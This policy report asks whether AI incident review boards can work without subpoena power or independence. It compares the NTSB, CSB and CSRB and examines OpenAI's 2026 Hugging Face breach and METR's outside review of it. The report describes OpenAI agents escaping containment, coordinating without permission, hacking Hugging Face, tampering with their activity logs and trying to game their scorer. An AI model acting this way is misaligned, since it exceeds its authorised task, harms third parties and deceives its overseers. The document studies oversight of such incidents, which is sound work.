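# Can AI incident review boards work without subpoena power or independence?

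## What an incident review board is, and three that already exist

An incident review board investigates a serious failure, explains why it happened and recommends changes. It cannot punish anyone or write rules. The best-known one is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes, train derailments and pipeline accidents. The United States has since modeled two others on it: the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), for industrial chemical accidents, and the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), for major hacks and software flaws.

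No US law creates a board like this for AI. The gap began to matter in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. By 23 July, the House had a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Another House bill would make developers of advanced AI report incidents and submit to outside audits. As of September, it was one of eleven AI bills that had cleared committee but not reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A bipartisan bill from November comes closest to an NTSB for AI. It would create a single review board for cyber and AI incidents, but it is still only a proposal (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and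 AI review board*).

Whoever designs an AI incident review board has to decide whether it can force companies to hand over evidence, and who may sit on it. Both choices are difficult because the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, hold most of the evidence about their own failures and employ many of the people who could interpret it. A board without legal powers depends on these companies' goodwill, and one that excludes their staff may struggle to understand the evidence. Could a board still work without the power to compel evidence, or with members who have ties to the companies or officials under review?

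### Boards, regulators, courts, auditors and databases

A regulator writes rules and penalises those who break them, so after an accident it mainly checks whether somebody broke one. A review board can also look for other causes. Jordan Barab, a former deputy assistant secretary at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, drew this contrast in Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mostly check for violations, while the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) looks for root causes, including ones that no regulation covers, such as worker fatigue or poor maintenance. When a toxic release killed a worker at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, in 2010, the CSB traced the release to a lack of planning, a lack of communication between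 plant operators and deferred maintenance.

Like the CSB, the NTSB has no power to punish. According to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), it may not regulate transport or start enforcement cases, which are jobs for agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). However, it does hear appeals from pilots and mariners whose certificates the FAA or the Coast Guard has acted against.

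The CSB's founding statute, reprinted in its *Legislative Authority*, bars anyone from using the board's conclusions, findings or recommendations in a suit for damages over an accident it investigated. The ban does not cover the underlying records, which the board must make public unless a company shows that publication would probably do substantial harm to its competitive position. Under the U.S. Code, most NTSB investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies. If the Attorney General concludes that an accident may have been an intentional crime, priority passes to the FBI, but the NTSB can continue its own investigation.

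An auditor who checks an AI system before release tests a claim that the system is safe, while a review board starts from an event that has cast doubt on such a claim. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, connects the two jobs by proposing that AI providers write a "national security case" before deployment, a structured argument that the system does not pose national security risks. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument, and providers would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then examine the system, mostly by querying it and partly by looking at its internals, and could require providers to fix their security and safety procedures.

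That final power would make Ortega's agency a regulator with its own investigators. US aviation splits these roles between the NTSB, which investigates, and the FAA, which makes rules. The proposal draws on both agencies.

An incident database only collects reports. It may show that a type of failure is becoming common, but it doesn't explain why. Boards still need reports to know where to look, which is why Congress told the CSB to issue regulations requiring companies to report accidental chemical releases.

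### How a subpoena works

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or to testify. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the NTSB's chairman, or the chairman's delegate, signs the board's subpoenas, which can summon witnesses or evidence from anywhere in the United States. If the recipient refuses, the board cannot impose a penalty. It has to bring a civil action to enforce the subpoena in a federal district court where the recipient lives, does business or happens to be. The court can punish the recipient for contempt only if the judge orders the recipient to comply and the recipient still refuses.

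A board needs a judge to enforce its subpoenas, and the judge may disagree with the board. After a chemical release in 2015, the company involved argued that the CSB could demand information only about the cause of that release, not about accidents that had not happened. A district judge agreed that some of the requests had little connection to the accident and refused to enforce those subpoenas. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then affirmed the board's authority to ask about potential future releases, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB's Subpoena Power Extends to Potential Chemical Releases*.

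Besides issuing subpoenas, the CSB can order companies that handle extremely hazardous substances to answer written questions. Its staff can enter a site where a serious release has occurred, inspect files and equipment, and take samples. It can also use the EPA's information-gathering powers.

Companies get some protection for the trade secrets they give the NTSB. The NTSB may share them with another federal agency or a congressional committee that asks for them, or with a court that will keep them confidential. It may publish them only to protect health and safety, and only after giving the company notice and a chance to comment.

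None of this helps if the records are gone. Evidence preservation is a duty to keep logs, model versions and other records after an incident so that investigators can examine them. Aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash, but an AI developer might delete logs or replace a model in the ordinary course of business, and investigators who issued a subpoena a month later would have nothing to collect.

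The CSRB has no subpoena power, so it cannot compel a company to cooperate (Greene 2025, *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*). Jeff Greene led the White House team that drafted the order creating the board and later served as a member.

### Independence from industry and from government

A board's independence involves at least two properties, though people often speak of it as a single property. A board can have one without the other.

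Independence from industry means that members and investigators have no stake in the companies under review or in their rivals, but actual rules can be narrower. When an air accident raises a substantial question about public safety, the NTSB may set up a special board of inquiry with two members from the public. Congress barred those two from having a financial interest in any aviation enterprise involved in the accident, but not from having one in a competitor.

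By contrast, Executive Order 14028, which President Biden issued in 2021, reserved places on the CSRB for companies that supply cybersecurity or software. The government initially appointed 15 of a possible 20 members, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Establishes Cyber Safety Review Board*. Including these companies leads to frequent recusals, in which members withdraw from a case because of a conflict of interest. Greene treats this as a drawback of the design, since people with the right expertise tend to have connections to the companies involved.

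The NTSB takes a middle position. Under what it calls the party system, the companies and unions involved in an accident supply experts to the investigation, but only the board's members vote on the probable cause.

Independence from government means that officials and agencies cannot choose the board's cases, edit its findings or dismiss its members at will. The NTSB began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress separated the two in 1974. Congress now requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aircraft accident, so no official can decide against investigating a crash because it is embarrassing. Other agencies may take part in an NTSB investigation but not in the decision about probable cause. The CSB has similar protection. No federal agency or court may review its reports, and it must investigate any chemical release that kills or seriously injures members of the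 public.

Members of both boards also have some protection against dismissal. The U.S. Code's *General organization* section on the NTSB lets the President remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, and the CSB's statute has the same three grounds. CSRB members have no such protection. The Secretary of Homeland Security picks the private-sector members, names the chair and convenes the board. The Trump administration dismissed all the members in January 2025, in the middle of a review.

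### What it means for a board to work

An incident review board works if it passes three tests. The first is fact-finding, or whether it learns what happened. The second is credibility, or whether the people who matter believe it, including the companies that have to act, the officials who might regulate them and the public. The third is uptake, or whether anyone carries out its recommendations.

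A board can do well on one test and badly on another. The CSRB's second review, of the hacking group Lapsus$, is a mild example, because it added little through fact-finding. Greene thinks the review produced good recommendations but that the board had no special insight to bring, since industry already knew the group well and many publications had covered it.

The tests also affect one another. In late 2024 the CSRB was reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telecommunications companies, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was helping the victims respond. Companies worried that CISA would pass what they said straight to the board. Greene, then a senior CISA official, spent a lot of time assuring them that it would not. The board's credibility problem put at risk the information that fact-finding depends on.

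Getting recommendations adopted is the hardest test for a body that can only recommend. The NTSB has issued 15,682 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients. It says many safety features began as one of these recommendations, and it credits its reputation for objectivity and thoroughness. But it made that claim in a request for funding, where it had reason to present itself favorably. Another plausible explanation is the backstop, an outside force such as a regulator, insurer, court or legislature that can impose consequences for refusing a board's recommendations. If the FAA can turn a recommendation into a rule, an airline has reason to take it seriously whatever it thinks of the NTSB.

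### The three boards compared

The boards differ widely in size. The NTSB had 416 employees in September 2025 and $145 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The CSB has fewer than 50 staff and about a tenth of that money. President Trump proposed closing it, but Congress gave it $14 million for 2026, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026). The CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* contains little beyond the President's renewed proposal of zero funding. EPA OIG (2026), the inspector general's office that oversees the CSB, listed operating without a full board as one of the board's two main management challenges.

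| | NTSB | CSB | CSRB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founded | 1967; separate from the Transportation Department since the 1974 Act | Congress authorised it in 1990; it began operating in 1998 | 2021 order |
| Legal basis | Statute (49 U.S.C. 1111 onward) | Statute (42 U.S.C. 7412(r)(6)) | Executive Order 14028 |
| Members | Five, at most three from one party, at least three with technical expertise | Five technical experts by law; two in office in November 2025 | Up to 20: officials from Defense, Justice, CISA, the NSA and the FBI, plus private-sector members |
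| Who appoints | President, with Senate consent | President, with Senate consent | Secretary of Homeland Security chooses the private-sector members |
| Who removes | President, on the three grounds in the statute | President, on the same three grounds | The administration, with no grounds required by the order |
| Subpoena power | Yes, through a district court | Yes, plus entry to sites and use of EPA powers | None |
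| Staff and budget | 416 employees; $145 million | Fewer than 50 employees; $14 million | The order sets neither; members keep their day jobs |
| Who must answer its recommendations | Transportation Secretary, within 90 days | EPA Administrator and Labor Secretary, within 180 days | Nobody |

Under the U.S. Code, the Transportation Secretary must answer NTSB recommendations but is free to refuse them. The Secretary must say in writing whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable for what it will adopt and reasons for what it refuses. Any refusal becomes public, because the NTSB must post each recommendation and response in a free online database. For airline operations, the Secretary must also report to Congress every year on unfinished and rejected recommendations and explain any missed deadlines.

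That statutory duty does not cover manufacturers, airlines or most of the NTSB's other recipients. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks them to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, and the board marks a recommendation as awaiting a response until they do. The CSB's statute likewise binds the two government officials but no chemical company. The CSRB sends its recommendations to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who passes them to the President, and the order sets no deadline for anyone to reply.

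## What happened when OpenAI let outsiders review a breach

No US board had the job of investigating the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, so outsiders learned about it largely on terms that OpenAI set. The company wrote its own technical report and invited METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and behavior of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine part of the incident and publish their findings. The investigators had no subpoena and no right to enter the building, so the case shows how much a review can learn when it relies entirely on the company's consent.

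### From intrusion to published reports

During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents escaped their containment environment, coordinated with one another without permission and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The dates of the outside review come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

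| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 12–26 | Agents in training runs start leaving one another notes on an internal OpenAI server. Around May 26, an internal team notices this and some unauthorized internet access. |
| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raises an alert and responders trace the activity to the hacking test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
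| July 4–7 | The server fails. Responders discover the compromise and rebuild the server. OpenAI resumes its hacking tests on July 7. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on July 13. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous AI agent of unknown origin. |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests. A day later it links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face. |
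| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
| July 29 | OpenAI and METR agree on the scope of an outside review, and the investigators arrive that evening. |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff describe the incident at the Black Hat security conference. |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports on the same day. |

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their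 own evidence.

The earlier rows are more awkward for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with them, and OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. One team had seen the agents' message board in late May, and the responders who handled the June 27 alert identified it too. Yet OpenAI wrote that in early July, neither the message board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response. An NTSB investigator would try to find out why the information didn't reach them. OpenAI said it was still separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

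### The terms of the review

OpenAI asked for the review, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reviewers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, on July 29–31, August 5–6 and August 15–16. The original plan covered only the first visit.

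News reports disagree about the period under review. Fortune gave it as July 7 to 13, while Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gave June 26 to July 13. OpenAI set the longer window, but nearly all the records the investigators saw date from July 7 or later. OpenAI told them it chose the window because a model first gained administrator access to the server on June 26 and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. The investigators' own analysis supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside their remit. The window excluded the notes that agents exchanged in May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

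The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI requested the last question, which is a reasonable one about causes but also the most likely to put some of the blame on the people who built the test.

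All other questions were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, and how good the company's investigation and planned fixes were. The investigators also did not examine how the behavior arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. This is a large omission by the standards of the existing boards. The agreement did not cover organizational failures like those the CSB found at DuPont, if OpenAI had any.

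The investigators interviewed nine researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data. They also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. METR had asked for more access than this in general proposals it published on July 28, a day before the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarized the proposals as calling for broad access for outside experts, including the ability to run the models involved and analyze training data.

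OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the review. The two sides exchanged drafts, comments and redactions from August 1 to August 24. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than a hundred times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. METR stated at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

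METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the data. It also disclosed that the investigators knew their report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting it and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

### How the investigators got more data

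OpenAI initially supplied about 80 transcripts of agent runs and a partial copy of the message board. The investigators asked for more, and by the end of the first visit they had about 285 transcripts and the full board of about 1.2 million entries, though most of it arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was.

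On August 3 the investigators proposed a broader set of records. OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the existing ones because assembling the rest would take substantial extra time, but it invited the investigators back to ask questions and continue their analysis. On the second visit, they checked how complete the transcripts were. In a random sample of 100 messages from the board, they found 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, then searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them and found only three of those agents. In their next draft, they wrote that the transcripts appeared to contain a minority of the relevant activity.

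OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the figure at roughly 30%. It then offered a third visit and about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The transcripts were selected by a transparent search similar to one the investigators had proposed. When the investigators reran the test, they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to a likely author.

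The order of events suggests that investigators without subpoena power have some leverage if they can publish the limits of what they saw. OpenAI found more data after it faced a report stating that its data covered less than half of the attack, though it never said that the drafts changed its mind. But this leverage only works on a company that cares what the report will say about its cooperation. Another company could have ended the review after two days, and the investigators could have objected only in print.

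### What the review found and what it left open

About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack fell outside their assigned task and sometimes raised ethical doubts, but those doubts very rarely limited what they did. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their activity. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and all the alterations were small-scale tests.

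METR concluded that the test did contribute, which was the question OpenAI had added. The test's developers had unintentionally made an estimated 30 to 40% of its tasks impossible to solve in the intended way, and an impossible task drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

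The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so the stories they picked out may be too charitable. METR noticed no deliberate deception, but was not confident it would have detected any.

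METR argued that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available, which seems right. But much of the evidence therefore reached the investigators through a model that the company under review had built and that had taken part in the incident.

By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that ran it. METR thought it unlikely that they had deleted or changed messages, but it had no transcripts from that final stage and could not rule it out. METR was also unsure what, if anything, the agents did with administrator credentials they had obtained on July 13. The review did not cover whether they used the board to attack targets other than Hugging Face.

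### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face agree on the outline of the breach, but OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motives differently. OpenAI called the agents' actions a byproduct of models trying to solve their test, and wrote that agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host relevant models, datasets and solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could get a passing score on tasks they could not solve. It examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, while 89 looked for solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the primary motive for about 60%, and solutions or records were for about 30%.

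METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap. The difference could still matter for prevention, because a developer that believes its agents were looking for answers would hide the answers, which does little to stop agents from trying to fool the scorer.

The two reports also differ in scope. OpenAI's 37-page report covers the missed warnings, the agents' attack on the company's own infrastructure and their use of other companies' services. It measures the damage at Hugging Face by what the agents reached, including 41 servers and four private code repositories. METR's 91-page report is mostly about how the agents reasoned and worked together. OpenAI saw METR's drafts and drew on the investigation for its own report, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

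As a result, METR never checked the most candid parts of OpenAI's account. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but it described them as experts retained to assist its lawyers. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but that their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures." That omission follows from the terms the researchers had accepted.

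OpenAI also wrote that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. METR thought the anti-hacking filters among them would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it had no mandate to test this.

Hugging Face could see what the intruders did to its systems, but not where they came from. According to Fortune (2026), it had published a 23-page report by July 29 with contributions from OpenAI, so the report isn't a fully separate check on OpenAI either. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reported that Hugging Face had closed the two routes by which the agents ran code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets, which is consistent with OpenAI's account that agents modified a private code repository but the change never reached production.

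Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on July 21 that his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Five weeks later, OpenAI published what it had missed in May and June.

### What the law required OpenAI to report

Neither the METR review nor OpenAI's technical report resulted from a legal duty to investigate. Within weeks of the breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026) cited it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* to argue for stronger rules on sharing information. California and the European Union already had reporting rules, and New York had passed some that were not yet in force.

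California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* lists a narrow set of such incidents: catastrophic risks that materialize, unauthorized transfer or modification of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and certain losses of control. A catastrophic risk means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

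At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The breach injured nobody and fell far short of the scale of damage in the law's definition. SB 53 also covers dangerously deceptive behavior by a model, and the agents did tamper with their own records, but as Mission Local describes the law, it applies to incidents outside an evaluation, and this one began inside one.

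A report to the state would not have told the public much. The public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The reports go to the governor and members of the legislature, sometimes with trade secrets redacted, and in 2027 the state is due to start publishing a report on the incidents it receives. Large developers also confidentially submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the California Legislature's digest of the act. Those assessments come closer to what went wrong at OpenAI, but again the developer writes them.

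The law might have been broader if Governor Gavin Newsom had not vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits of the leading companies' safety practices, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered this incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, but since the breach they have called for SB 53 to be stronger.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply in July. It will require developers to disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. That sounds like the July breach, but a similar incident could fall below New York's threshold too, because the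 state aligned some of its key definitions with California's.

The report can be brief. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

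European law requires more. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it had to, but they warn that the Act may not cover future incidents.

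Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, questions whether the duty applied, because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and the reporting duty relates to market access. The exemption fits the research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when its agents joined the attack.

OpenAI's other dealings with the AI Office also show that much depends on how the company reads the reporting rule. In September a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a more recently discovered incident known as "RubyGems," although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv noted that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI did file a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had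 taken over in the spring to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when it received that report.

None of these rules automatically triggers an investigation into what happened. In California and New York, the duty ends with a filing. The attorneys general enforce the law, so they look for violations, and California's Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the breach. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for key records, with little success according to Mission Local, and some legislators now want a federal review board.

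The EU comes closest to an outside investigation with legal force. On August 2, almost three weeks after the intrusion ended, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also seek fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In October it sent information requests to OpenAI, and to Anthropic over a separate incident, after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews, quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The questions about security and external evaluation overlap with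 what OpenAI had kept out of METR's scope.

Even so, the AI Office, as a regulator, would ask whether OpenAI broke the Act. If it found that the Act exempts internal research, the case could end without any public explanation of why the June alert did not stop the tests. As of December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

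## The case that a voluntary board with industry members can work

A voluntary AI incident review board would have no subpoena power, and some of its members would come from the industry it reviews. One reason to think such a board could work is that METR learned a good deal about the July breach from records OpenAI chose to hand over.

The people who understand frontier AI systems mostly work for the companies that build them. An outsider who asks why nobody acted on an alert may not recognize an evasive answer, but someone who has run a similar monitoring system probably will. Greene defends the CSRB's mixed membership on similar grounds, arguing that government, companies, universities and civil society each hold part of the expertise a board needs to get a review right.

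Companies also speak more freely when nobody can use their words against them. An engineer who expects a fine or a lawsuit will answer through a lawyer and volunteer nothing. A board that can't punish anyone gives that engineer less to fear, so it may hear about mistakes that a regulator would have to investigate to find.

A voluntary board can start quickly. The CSB took eight years to open after Congress authorized it, while the CSRB was running by February 2022, the year after President Biden's order. METR needed only an agreement with OpenAI to start. Private bodies have also tested for safety before the law required it. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers funded in 1894 because nobody else was testing whether new electrical devices would burn buildings down. Decades later, OSHA made that private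 system part of workplace law.

Finally, a company that refuses to cooperate looks guilty to its customers and to legislators, so it has a reason to help even if nobody can make it. Concern about appearances may also have helped METR get more records from OpenAI.

The CSRB is the best test of these claims, because it had industry members and no subpoena power and still finished three reviews.

### Log4j and Lapsus$

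The Cyber Safety Review Board's first case was a serious flaw in Log4j, free software that the board said developers have integrated into millions of systems. The flaw became public in December 2021. Robert Silvers, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, chaired the review. His deputy was Heather Adkins, a vice president at Google, according to *CSRB Review*, the board's summary of its findings.

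About 80 organizations and individuals took part in the board's Log4j review, according to ASIS International's *The Long Tail of Log4j*, though the board could not have forced any of them to. Even the Chinese government, which a US subpoena could not have compelled to respond, answered a question. The board asked China's ambassador what the Chinese company Alibaba had told the authorities about the flaw. CBS News reported the government's reply that Alibaba had notified China's industry ministry on December 13, 2021. That was 19 days after the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, learned of the problem.

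The board found that the organizations that coped best knew where they used Log4j and had the staff and procedures to act on that knowledge. Few could do this as fast as the flaw required, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks*. The board had published its report by July 2022, about five months after it was set up. The report made 19 recommendations, according to the official announcement, which the blogger Dissent (2022) reposted in *DHS*.

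In the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of Inaugural Proceedings* (2023), the chair and deputy chair called its first review a "successful proof of concept" and said the board had established significant facts that were new to the security community. They were judging their own work, but producing a report in five months with input from about 80 voluntary participants is a good start. It was also an easy case because no company owned the flaw, so few participants would have had much to hide.

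The second review, of the hacking group Lapsus$, was similarly easy because the culprits were criminals. The board described how the group used simple tactics to get into major organizations, and recommended phishing-resistant logins and better security at phone carriers. Greene now thinks the board should review only specific incidents and leave hacking groups and general issues to others. He thinks Log4j probably qualifies as a specific incident, though he considers it a close call.

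### The Microsoft review

The third review was harder because it examined one company's mistakes. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that US investigators link to China broke into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

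When a user logs in to an online service, it issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens let the forged ones open business and government accounts too. This gave the hackers access to almost any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service.

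Microsoft did not notice the intrusion until the State Department contacted it on June 16. The department had detected the intrusion through an alert its own staff had written. That alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium license.

The secretary of homeland security assigned the case to the board in August 2023. From November, Microsoft gave the board briefings and written answers, and the chair and deputy chair later thanked it for its "full cooperation." Much of what it disclosed was unflattering:

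- Microsoft used to replace its consumer signing keys by hand. It stopped doing so altogether in 2021, after a major outage linked to the process, and it had no system to warn staff that an old key was still active.
- The same hackers had been inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. They got in through an engineer who had joined from a company that Microsoft bought, and whose device they had already compromised.
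- Microsoft had drawn up 46 theories of how the hackers got the key, including a theft by an insider and a quantum computer that could break encryption. Nine months after the discovery, it was still investigating them.

Microsoft's competitors also spoke to the board. Google explained that it records many of the tokens it issues in a database, so it can reject any it did not issue. Amazon's cloud business described a system in which each signature authorizes only one specific action. Oracle said each customer has its own keys. The competitors had an interest in describing their systems favorably, but their accounts helped the board show that Microsoft lacked protections that already existed elsewhere. An outsider could have collected this information, though it helps to have board members who know which questions to ask.

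The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred." It found Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul. It recommended that the chief executive and directors publish a plan for reform with specific dates, and that the company consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until security had substantially improved. So a board with industry members can harshly criticize one of the industry's largest companies, at least when members with conflicts recuse themselves.

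### The statement Microsoft took six months to correct

On September 6, 2023, Microsoft published a blog post on how the hackers had probably obtained the key. The company said a system crash in April 2021 had left behind a file containing the key. Somebody then moved the file to a less protected part of the network, where the hackers could reach it through the engineer's account.

Soon after publishing the post, Microsoft realized it had found no such file. It told the board so in November but left the post unchanged. The board kept asking about a correction. Microsoft said it believed the errors were "not material," and that explaining how it was deciding whether to update the post would reveal privileged communications with its lawyers. It added a correction on March 12, 2024, eight days before the date on the board's report.

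The episode is good evidence for voluntary review, up to a point. Microsoft itself told the board that a public statement was wrong, and the board got it corrected without any legal power. But for six months, while the board could only keep asking, Microsoft's customers had to judge their own risks using an explanation the company knew it could not support.

The board also used the admission against Microsoft, citing the delay in correcting the post as one of seven grounds for calling the company's security culture inadequate. The board was right to include it, since customers needed to know. Still, a lawyer who reads that report before another company's first interview might well advise the company to admit less.

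The board never learned how or when the hackers stole the key, because Microsoft did not have the logs that would have shown it, and a subpoena could not have produced them. The board also could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys and sensitive data. It recommended that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep the records for at least two years after a key expires.

### How Microsoft responded

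After the report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told all employees to "Do Security" if they had to choose between security and another priority. Greene counts this as a considerable achievement for a board less than three years old. Joyce (2024), a member of the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to clear out old technical problems and improve its basic security.

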